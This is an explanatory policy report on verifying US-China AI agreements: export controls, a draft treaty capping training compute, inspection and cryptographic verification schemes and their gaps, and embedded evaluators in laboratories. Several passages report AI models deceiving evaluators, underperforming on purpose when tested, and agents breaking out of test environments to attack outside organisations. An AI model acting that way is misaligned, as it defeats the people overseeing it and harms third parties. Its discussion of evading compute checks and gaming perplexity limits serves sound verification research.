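Some Western critics think the controls also remove China's motive for a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They still want Washington to use the threat of throttling to win a deal that binds both sides. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time, and cites a 2025 report that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became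 permanent.

Sinha's article makes a related argument using a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to Sinha, this outcome disappears when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting its chip supply does not remove it. He notes that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. However, the model concerns the laggard's motives, and a government that wants to sprint will do less damage if it lacks the chips to get far. Controls and shared evidence of danger could work together if the controls do not convince Beijing that the evidence is propaganda.

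### What the controls could buy

Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a reward keeps a state honest. Relief from chip controls could be that reward, but only if China would get it for complying. If the controls will stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to accept limits on its laboratories.

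Washington has relaxed controls several times since 2025, always for something other than AI safety.

| Date | What Washington relaxed | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ban on selling China Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit earlier limits | Rare-earth magnets, according to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick |
| November 2025 | For a year, a rule that extended trade restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones | Part of a trade truce in which China suspended its new rare-earth limits |
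| December 2025 | Announced that it would allow sales of the stronger H200 chip | A quarter of the revenue |

Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that the November suspension followed trade negotiations with China. The bargains show that controls can win concessions, but also that China can force concessions, since it was threatening American factories with shortages at the time. The H20 chip proved a poor inducement. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in it and discouraged companies from buying it.

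American officials said that export controls were off the agenda for the September 2026 AI talks. This is consistent with the recommendations of Amodei and of Campbell and Sullivan. But chip controls had been Beijing's main complaint at Geneva, and taking them off the agenda removed the concession it most wanted. The two governments agreed only on a dialogue and an incident channel, which required neither to give up much. When BIS announced the November rule, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Scott Bessent therefore runs the department that wrote the new restriction and also leads the AI dialogue with China. He is well placed to trade the restriction for concessions in the dialogue, but there is no public sign that he has offered to.

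If Washington decided to trade, it would matter whether it could withdraw the concession. A chip works for years after delivery, and chipmaking machines would help China do without American chips, but a data centre that rents out computing can cut off a customer the same day. Washington could raise the 12-million threshold for Chinese companies that agreed to report their large training runs, and lower it again after a breach. Beijing might refuse, since its leading companies would be working on machines that foreigners control, but the arrangement would at least tie a reward to conduct that outsiders could check.

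Controls could also help a deal even if the United States did not trade them away. If China were short of chips, it would gain less from secretly breaking a limit, so by Coe and Vaynman's logic the United States could accept weaker evidence of compliance. Likewise, the United States would gain more from cheating the further ahead it was, so Beijing would want better evidence about American laboratories. Anthropic's claim that talks go best from a large lead covers only the American side of this problem.

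### Counting chips while China still imports them

Limits on supply also make a rival's compute easier to count, because China's access to advanced chips still depends on a few foreign companies. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Sales records, licences and customs data could therefore show much of the computing power that Chinese laboratories use. The November rule adds another source, since suppliers must find out whether Chinese companies own or control a data centre's customers.

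The controls also make China's compute harder to count. A legal sale leaves an invoice, but smugglers hide their sales, so a total ban can make the count less accurate even as it reduces the supply. Scarcity also gives Beijing a reason to fund its own chip industry, and as that industry grows, American records will cover a shrinking share of China's compute. Even before then, a Chinese company that loses access to a Malaysian data centre under the November rule may move its work to one in China, where no American supplier has to ask who the customer is.

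## Proposals to verify limits on AI training

Sales records can help estimate how many advanced chips have reached China, but not how they are used. Verifying a treaty that limited AI training would require knowing both the number of chips and their use in American and Chinese data centres. Of the AI requests the two governments could make of each other, a training limit is the closest to SALT I's freeze on missile launchers.

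Interest in verification tools grew in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Institute for Progress (IFP) counts more than 1,300 signatories. They said that their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would bring serious risks. They wanted the US government to build the capacity to "pace" it through international coordination.

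The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, not a slowdown itself. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, IFP's Fist, Khan and colleagues doubt whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, but they want the United States to develop verification technology anyway because nobody could improvise it later. IFP also recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

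### A draft treaty

The most detailed draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), goes much further than pacing and proposes to stop the advance of AI, possibly for decades. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which has long argued that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. The draft is useful even to readers who find that unlikely, because a milder limit would need many of the same checks.

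| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-class chips together | Only in declared and monitored facilities |
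| Research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train | Monitored or banned |

The ceiling is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling there because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would rather limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training.

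Each state would have 120 days to gather its clusters above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities. The limit is meant to spare hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would exchange registers of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update them every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Such tracking looks feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential for producing them.

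Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to find out what the chips were doing. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not check. The inspectors' job would be harder than that of the Americans at Votkinsk, where missiles could leave the factory only through the gate, because a trained model can be sent out over a network cable.

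Approval for medium-sized training runs would be intrusive for both countries. A Chinese inspector in Texas could read an American company's training code and data and then refuse to let the run start. The treaty's technical body could also ask for copies of the model, and it would have to pass any information relevant to compliance to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Under that wording, the rival government could obtain a company's model.

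Challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites would require a state to open a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need the consent of every member of an executive council, initially the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, much as Moscow could veto complaints about its biological weapons at the UN Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse such inspections, though no member has ever requested one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches instead.

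How much checking a government would need depends on what its leaders expect from superintelligence. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the more a state could gain by cheating, the more detection is needed. Leaders who shared MIRI's fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, including the cheat, would see nothing to gain and might accept modest checks. Leaders who thought it would give its owner lasting dominance would see an enormous gain and could hardly ever feel safe. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory, but the treaty would hold only if both governments shared that view and each knew that the other did.

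### The size of a forbidden training run

It is possible to estimate how large a secret run at the ceiling would be. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that 40 per cent of this speed is useful, or about $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP a second. Then the run needs

$$\frac{10^{24}}{4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{9}\ \text{chip-seconds} \approx 29{,}000\ \text{chip-days},$$

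which is 1,000 chips working for 29 days. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $31 million. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the whole cluster needs about 1.5 megawatts.

The table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard a cluster of each size would be to find.

| H100-class chips | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Power | Finding the site |
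|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 150 megawatts | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 15 megawatts | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.5 megawatts | Unclear |
| 100 | 9½ months | 150 kilowatts | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 5 years | 24 kilowatts | No duty to declare it |

Training times depend on the assumed speed of the chips. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and chips that are busy half the time, which makes training about two and a half times as fast, so 1,000 chips would finish in 12 days. Using 8-bit numbers would not let a developer fit a bigger run under the ceiling, because the draft counts every operation whatever its format, but the faster training would give inspectors less time to notice the run.

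Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, more than 600 times the power of the 1,000-chip cluster. Satellite images can reveal a site that size by its halls, substations and cooling plant. The smaller cluster uses only 1.5 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,200 American homes. Its chips would fit into 125 servers on one floor of an ordinary building, or in a corner of a data centre that already hosts websites, so an image would show nothing new. Even at a known site, satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing.

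### Checking a computation without seeing it

At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but must not learn too much about what is on them, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model.

A government may not need to see a model's weights if the claim it wants to check is narrow enough. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives three examples of such claims: that certain chips are only running models and not training them, that the model they run passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data.

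Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also begin by turning broad goals into checkable claims. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published the paper on 24 November, and its authors come from both sides. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and stress that some mechanisms are more mature than others. Other designs provide examples of each approach.

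Oversight relies on people who examine sites, records and staff. Regulators have stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Someone auditing an AI company can work on the company's own machines, under supervision, and take away only a report, so the weights stay there. This approach needs no new technology, and some American companies have already admitted embedded evaluators. However, an auditor from a rival state may also be a spy, and will remember what they see. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, therefore recommends using code for inspections instead. Both sides can read a program before it runs and confirm that it will keep or transmit only what the task requires. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated the idea with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute.

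The main tool of the proof-based approach is the cryptographic commitment. A developer puts a file $m$ and a random number $r$ through a public function $H$, which returns a short string, $c=H(r,m)$. Nobody can work backwards from $c$ to the file or feasibly find another file that gives the same string. The developer gives $c$ to a checker, who can recompute the string and confirm that the file is the original if the developer later shares $r$ and $m$.

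To prove how it trained a model, a developer could commit to its code, its data and the state of the model at 10,000 points during training. The checker would pick some intervals at random, rerun each from its saved starting state, and compare the result with the next saved state. If the developer had falsified a share $f$ of the intervals, $n$ random reruns would expose at least one with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. For $f=0.01$ and $n=300$ this is 95 per cent, and the reruns would use only 3 per cent of the original computation.

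The commitments reveal nothing about the weights, but the reruns need the model itself, so they must run on a machine that cannot leak it. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre, notes that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing weights or data. This works for small computations, but with known methods, a purely mathematical proof of a frontier training run would take far more computation than the training itself.

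Commitments also cover only the work that a developer declares, but infrastructure can help reveal undeclared work. If 1,000 declared chips draw full power for 29 days but the declared work accounts for only half of the computation, the checker knows that some work is missing without having seen it. A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables, and inspectors would need to check only those. With the training methods of 2025, chips have to exchange much more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so a company with slow cables could serve its customers but could hardly train.

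Harack and colleagues combine all three approaches in a design from July 2025:

1. Both governments inspect the hardware in a data centre and then monitor it, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
2. While the chips work, the data centre produces commitments to the code, data and model involved. Either the chips do this themselves, using security features that some leading ones already have, or special devices on the network do it.
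3. The company sends the actual files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together. A program there confirms that the files match the commitments.
4. The program checks the files against the agreed rules, runs any secret tests that the other government has supplied, and releases only the result.

The rival never sees the company's weights or reveals its tests to the company. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might design and install the network devices after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. They acknowledged many open questions about the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale.

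By late 2026 this work had reached the prototype stage. Amodo is building a pilot that taps the network of a single rack of Nvidia chips and reruns the declared work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its failures and successes. No government has announced plans for a neutral data centre.

Such a centre would also need chips that both governments trust. Beijing's suspicion of Nvidia's H20 suggests that it would refuse American chips, and Washington would hardly rely on Huawei's. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that adversaries can agree to physical inspection but probably not to a shared chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) avoids the problem by having each side supply a computer it trusts. Both computers rerun the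 declared work, and the two sides compare the results. The checker's computer would presumably have to stay on the site permanently, since it would have processed the other side's model.

### What the checks would miss

All these methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A state could equip one with smuggled chips. At 2025 prices, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case could have held tens of thousands of chips, many times the 1,000 in the example. To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity data, intelligence and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

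A cheater could also spread the work over many sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips would total about 1,000 chips, and each group would use only 24 kilowatts. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and bans research into this kind of training, but inspectors would still have to find the groups. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many sites will soon be almost as efficient as training at one, so their checks have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

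Better algorithms would gradually make the ceiling ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 1,000 chips for 29 days would need about 111 chips for the same period two years later and 12 after four years, fewer than the 16 that anyone may own without declaring them. The draft therefore bans research as well as training. Scher and colleagues note that without the research ban, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable.

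Research is much harder to detect than large-scale training. According to Scher, a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, found that about half had taken fewer than eight H100s to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important show their full value only at scale, so a secret laboratory would want to test its discoveries on a big cluster. Those clusters would be monitored, and reviewers could look for training methods that nobody had published or approved. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research elsewhere. The check fails only if the state also has a large secret cluster, which is the easiest kind to find.

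Companies can also do dangerous things with models they already have. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty that would stop new training but let companies keep running existing models, because they judged that those models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By July 2026, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* thought their companies were close to automating AI research. If they are right, a company could obey every limit on training while using thousands of copies of its existing model to develop better algorithms.

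To stop this, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask models to do and what the models produce. Software could flag research requests, and companies already use similar software to detect other forbidden uses. But users can disguise their requests, and running a model takes so few chips that the monitoring would have to cover nearly all chips. Anyone can also download many models above the draft's ceiling.

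Automating AI research would also remove one of the best sources of evidence about secret projects. Perhaps a few thousand or tens of thousands of people can now advance the frontier, and a secret project would have to recruit some of them, any of whom might talk. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only compute. Governments would face fewer legal objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people, but they would have to find the systems first.

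Even perfect detection might come too late. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could reach the ceiling in 7 hours, and match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4 in about 6 days. A government that expelled the inspectors could have a frontier-scale model within a couple of weeks, whereas six years passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and Moscow's admission. Scher and colleagues considered a treaty that would destroy existing chips, which might extend the warning time to a decade or more. They rejected this to preserve the benefits of current AI, and chose to rely on sanctions and, if those failed, other means of disrupting the offender's work. A threat to disable a nuclear power's data centres would be hard to carry out without risking war.

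### Limiting ability instead of computation

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on a different kind of limit, one on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two want to measure ability by perplexity, an idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

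Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability $p_i$ that it assigned to each word that actually came next. For $N$ words, the perplexity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. The measure addresses a weakness of compute limits, because a model improved by better algorithms would have a lower perplexity even if training it took no more computation. It would also suit the Oxford design, since a neutral data centre could test an encrypted model on text that the other side had kept secret.

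Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. He also thinks the measure is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

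The objections are strong when the measure serves as a legal limit. Developers normally want good scores, but a developer trying to evade a limit would want a bad one, which is much easier to get. For example, it could make the model less confident in all its predictions. This would raise the model's perplexity without changing its first choice for each word, so the model would keep most of its ability. A careful tester could correct for this trick, but perhaps not for other tricks. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at programming or mathematics without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity could therefore shift competition to reinforcement learning, as SALT I shifted it from missiles to warheads.

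Another advantage of a compute limit is that inspectors can check it before and during a training run. Nobody can measure perplexity until the model exists, and by then the company may already be using it. A perplexity limit would also be easier for the United States to verify than for China, because Washington could test openly released Chinese models itself, while Beijing would have to trust OpenAI and Anthropic or get access to their models. Neither government could test a model that a laboratory kept secret.

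### The laws and people that the scheme needs

A ceiling on training limits conduct, but the research ban that protects it would change how both countries govern themselves. Each state would have to create or empower an agency to stay in contact with researchers working near the banned fields and punish those who entered them. In the United States this might be unconstitutional. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech.

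Beijing could pass and enforce such a ban more easily, but Washington would find it harder to learn whether Beijing applied it to its own laboratories. An American government that ran a secret programme would risk exposure by journalists, Congress or lawsuits. Beijing would face no comparable pressure at home, so American confidence would depend more on the treaty's own checks.

The draft relies partly on tracking specialists for this assurance. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Governments would track where former frontier researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government overseeing to prevent misconduct. That overseer would protect the researcher from foreign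 pressure, but the researcher's own government could still apply pressure. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector in Iraq, reported that the people his team had asked to interview privately would speak only with an Iraqi official present.

Whistleblowers are even more important, because they can reveal what satellites and network devices cannot detect. Scher ranks them with intelligence gathering as probably the most effective means of finding secret projects, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short scientific brief, lists their protection among its main mechanisms. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports this judgement, since the decisive evidence came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik. Scher and colleagues propose voiding contracts that forbid people to report violations, outlawing retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, and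 having states offer asylum and safe passage. Scher also raises the possibility of rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

Neither China nor the United States would easily agree to protect people who expose secret AI projects. In China it is a serious crime to give state secrets to foreigners, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. A promise of protection would therefore mean little unless the party let the courts enforce it against the party itself. The United States charged Edward Snowden with espionage, and he found refuge in Russia, a rival state, where he has lived since 2013. He exposed surveillance rather than a treaty breach, but American officials would probably feel much the same about an engineer who took evidence of a secret AI project to Beijing.

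Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI projects a serious offence, even for people acting on a superior's orders, and tell everyone to report them. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered his staff to report any activity outside the agency's legal charter. A similar order from Xi or Trump would be visible to the other side. It would be easy to issue and might make a Chinese or American official hesitate before joining a secret project, but a leader who had authorised the project could issue the order anyway.

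Scher also warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression. A state could use a register of AI specialists, monitoring software on their computers and regular interviews to control scientists for reasons unrelated to AI. Washington would be asking Beijing to watch its scientists more closely while letting them speak freely to foreigners.

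## Domestic AI rules and outside evaluators inside laboratories

A limit on AI training would work only if each government policed its own laboratories. The United States and China both already have some rules for laboratories, and either could ask the other to strengthen its rules instead of negotiating a ceiling on compute.

### China's binding rules

China's main binding rules on AI models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and directs its censorship, brought them into force with six other agencies in August 2023. The measures cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Before launch, a company whose service could sway public opinion must file details of its algorithm and go through a security assessment. The regulator's public list of services that have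 completed the process had 346 entries by March 2025.

A national standard requires companies to write at least 2,000 test questions and put a random sample of 1,000 or more to the model, which must answer at least 90 per cent acceptably. It lists 31 risks to assess. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and the others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. None of the 31 risks is that a model escapes its developer's control.

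The measures also let regulators inspect a service and require the company to explain where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how the algorithm works. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that regulators can use these powers to scrutinise how a company trained the underlying model. But the measures apply only to companies that provide services to the public, so they don't cover a laboratory that uses a powerful model only for its own research. Zhao points out that they may not cover a company that only releases a model's weights either.

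Outsiders can see some of how China's Cyberspace Administration enforces its AI rules. The regulator said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign, including unregistered services and voice-cloning tools. But its published cases are mostly about content and fraud, so a foreign government can learn very little from them about how DeepSeek tests a model before its own engineers start using it.

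### What Chinese guidance says about loss of control

Chinese officials worry about frontier risks but have addressed them mostly through guidance. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) as the third version in three years. The committee drew on research institutes and companies and worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The first version, in 2024, already mentioned AI that might replicate itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

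The new version treats some of these risks as already present. Its preface says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond human control. It lists models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. One passage describes models that deliberately performed worse after noticing a test, and others that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

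Zhao notes that the framework asks developers to check safety during training but gives no outside evaluator a legal right to watch. The framework could still lead to binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that leading Chinese laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, had contributed to the previous version. It suggested that this version might become a foundation for later policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a less hopeful reading, that the regulator has been in no hurry to issue new binding laws and uses the yearly updates to stay influential.

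China's AI rules are most developed for agents. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines listing "operational loss of control" as a risk and instructing developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Outlook India reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Tse says would be the first in the world.

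### What Washington could show Beijing

The United States has no federal law on the safety of frontier models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing such models. He had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead (Fortune, 2026). Companies take part voluntarily, and the White House has no plans to publish its review framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which would give the work to a civilian agency. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-sponsored the bill, wants oversight "where it can be seen and questioned", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

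The US government has acted more forcefully than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, Washington used an export control order to restrict foreign access to it, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. The government later lifted the order for that model, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Beijing could see from this that Washington can stop a release within days, but not what rule Washington would use to decide whether to do so again.

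In September, Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document specifies no common auditor or testing method.

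In the United States, binding AI rules come mostly from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The largest must publish their safety frameworks, and all must report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI (2026) cited California's law and the European Union's rules in a document matching its practices to "emerging legal requirements". Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

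| Measure | Force | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures | Binding on public services | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
| China: guidelines on agents | Official guidelines | The three agencies that issued them |
| China: Framework 3.0 | Guidance | TC260, which has no power to punish |
| US: reviews of frontier models | Voluntary, with unpublished criteria | White House |
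| US: Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | The companies themselves |
| California: transparency law | Binding | State officials |
| Illinois: audit law | Binding, with audits from 2028 | State officials |

Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that observers read as setting out China's conditions. It said that if Washington wanted to talk about rules, it must first prove that they worked on American companies, and suggested that Washington investigate those companies and put them through third-party audits. The Center for American Progress judges in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the United States has mostly met this condition, citing state attorneys general's investigations of OpenAI and the coming audits in Illinois. It also notes that the federal reviews exempt Chinese open-weight models,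 so American models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do.

That judgement is too generous. A secret framework proves nothing to a rival, the Accord is not binding, and the first audits that Illinois requires are more than a year away. An American negotiator can't promise what Illinois or California will do, since the federal government does not run them. If Beijing asked for an independent regulator with access to laboratories, Washington would have none to show. Its best evidence would be public litigation, which China can't easily match. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A foreign government can read the complaint and follow the trial.

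### Evaluators with a desk in the laboratory

In one of the alleged incidents, in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei gave this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. Under his plan, evaluators embedded in each frontier company would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He called this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared it to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the bank.

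The largest American banks host resident examiners, a precedent for evaluators inside AI laboratories, but bank examiners don't always act on the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's examiners had 31 warnings open against it, about three times the usual number for similar banks, but they hadn't used their legal powers in time. An evaluator whom an AI company has invited in can see problems but has no power to order a change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore wants Congress to write embedded evaluators into law.

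In October, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, along with company computers and office space. The first six are staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

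Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. The company plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. One of these is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, each assigned a topic. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, is sending six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against it and whether the company would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

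*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, describes the terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement. The post argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September.

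Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo talks to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

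These limits matter for cooperation with China because a foreign government would depend on what evaluators publish. Washington and Beijing can read METR's reports but will never see its notes, and METR's right to contest a redaction lets them see roughly where something is missing. Publication rights are therefore more valuable to a rival than deep access that ends in a confidential memo. So far the companies have set the terms, and they also choose the evaluators and can end the arrangements.

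### Whether a rival would trust them

China has not proposed embedded evaluators. Its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, according to The Straits Times, and state-backed bodies already offer them. The best known is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, part of the industry ministry. In February 2026 the academy added deception, loss of control and model self-awareness to its safety benchmark, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Companies register themselves for the assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes.

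Washington would hesitate to rely on an evaluator whose ministry also promotes the AI industry. Beijing could raise a similar objection to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also houses the bureau that restricts chip exports to China. Concordia AI is more independent than the academy, but no group based in Beijing could publish a damaging report on a national champion if the authorities objected.

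American inspectors have overcome this kind of problem once, in accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies that sell shares in the United States. For more than a decade Beijing kept it from inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board couldn't inspect for three years running. Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022. The board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, chose which files to read and interviewed the auditors. The board later reported serious faults in seven of the eight audits it examined.

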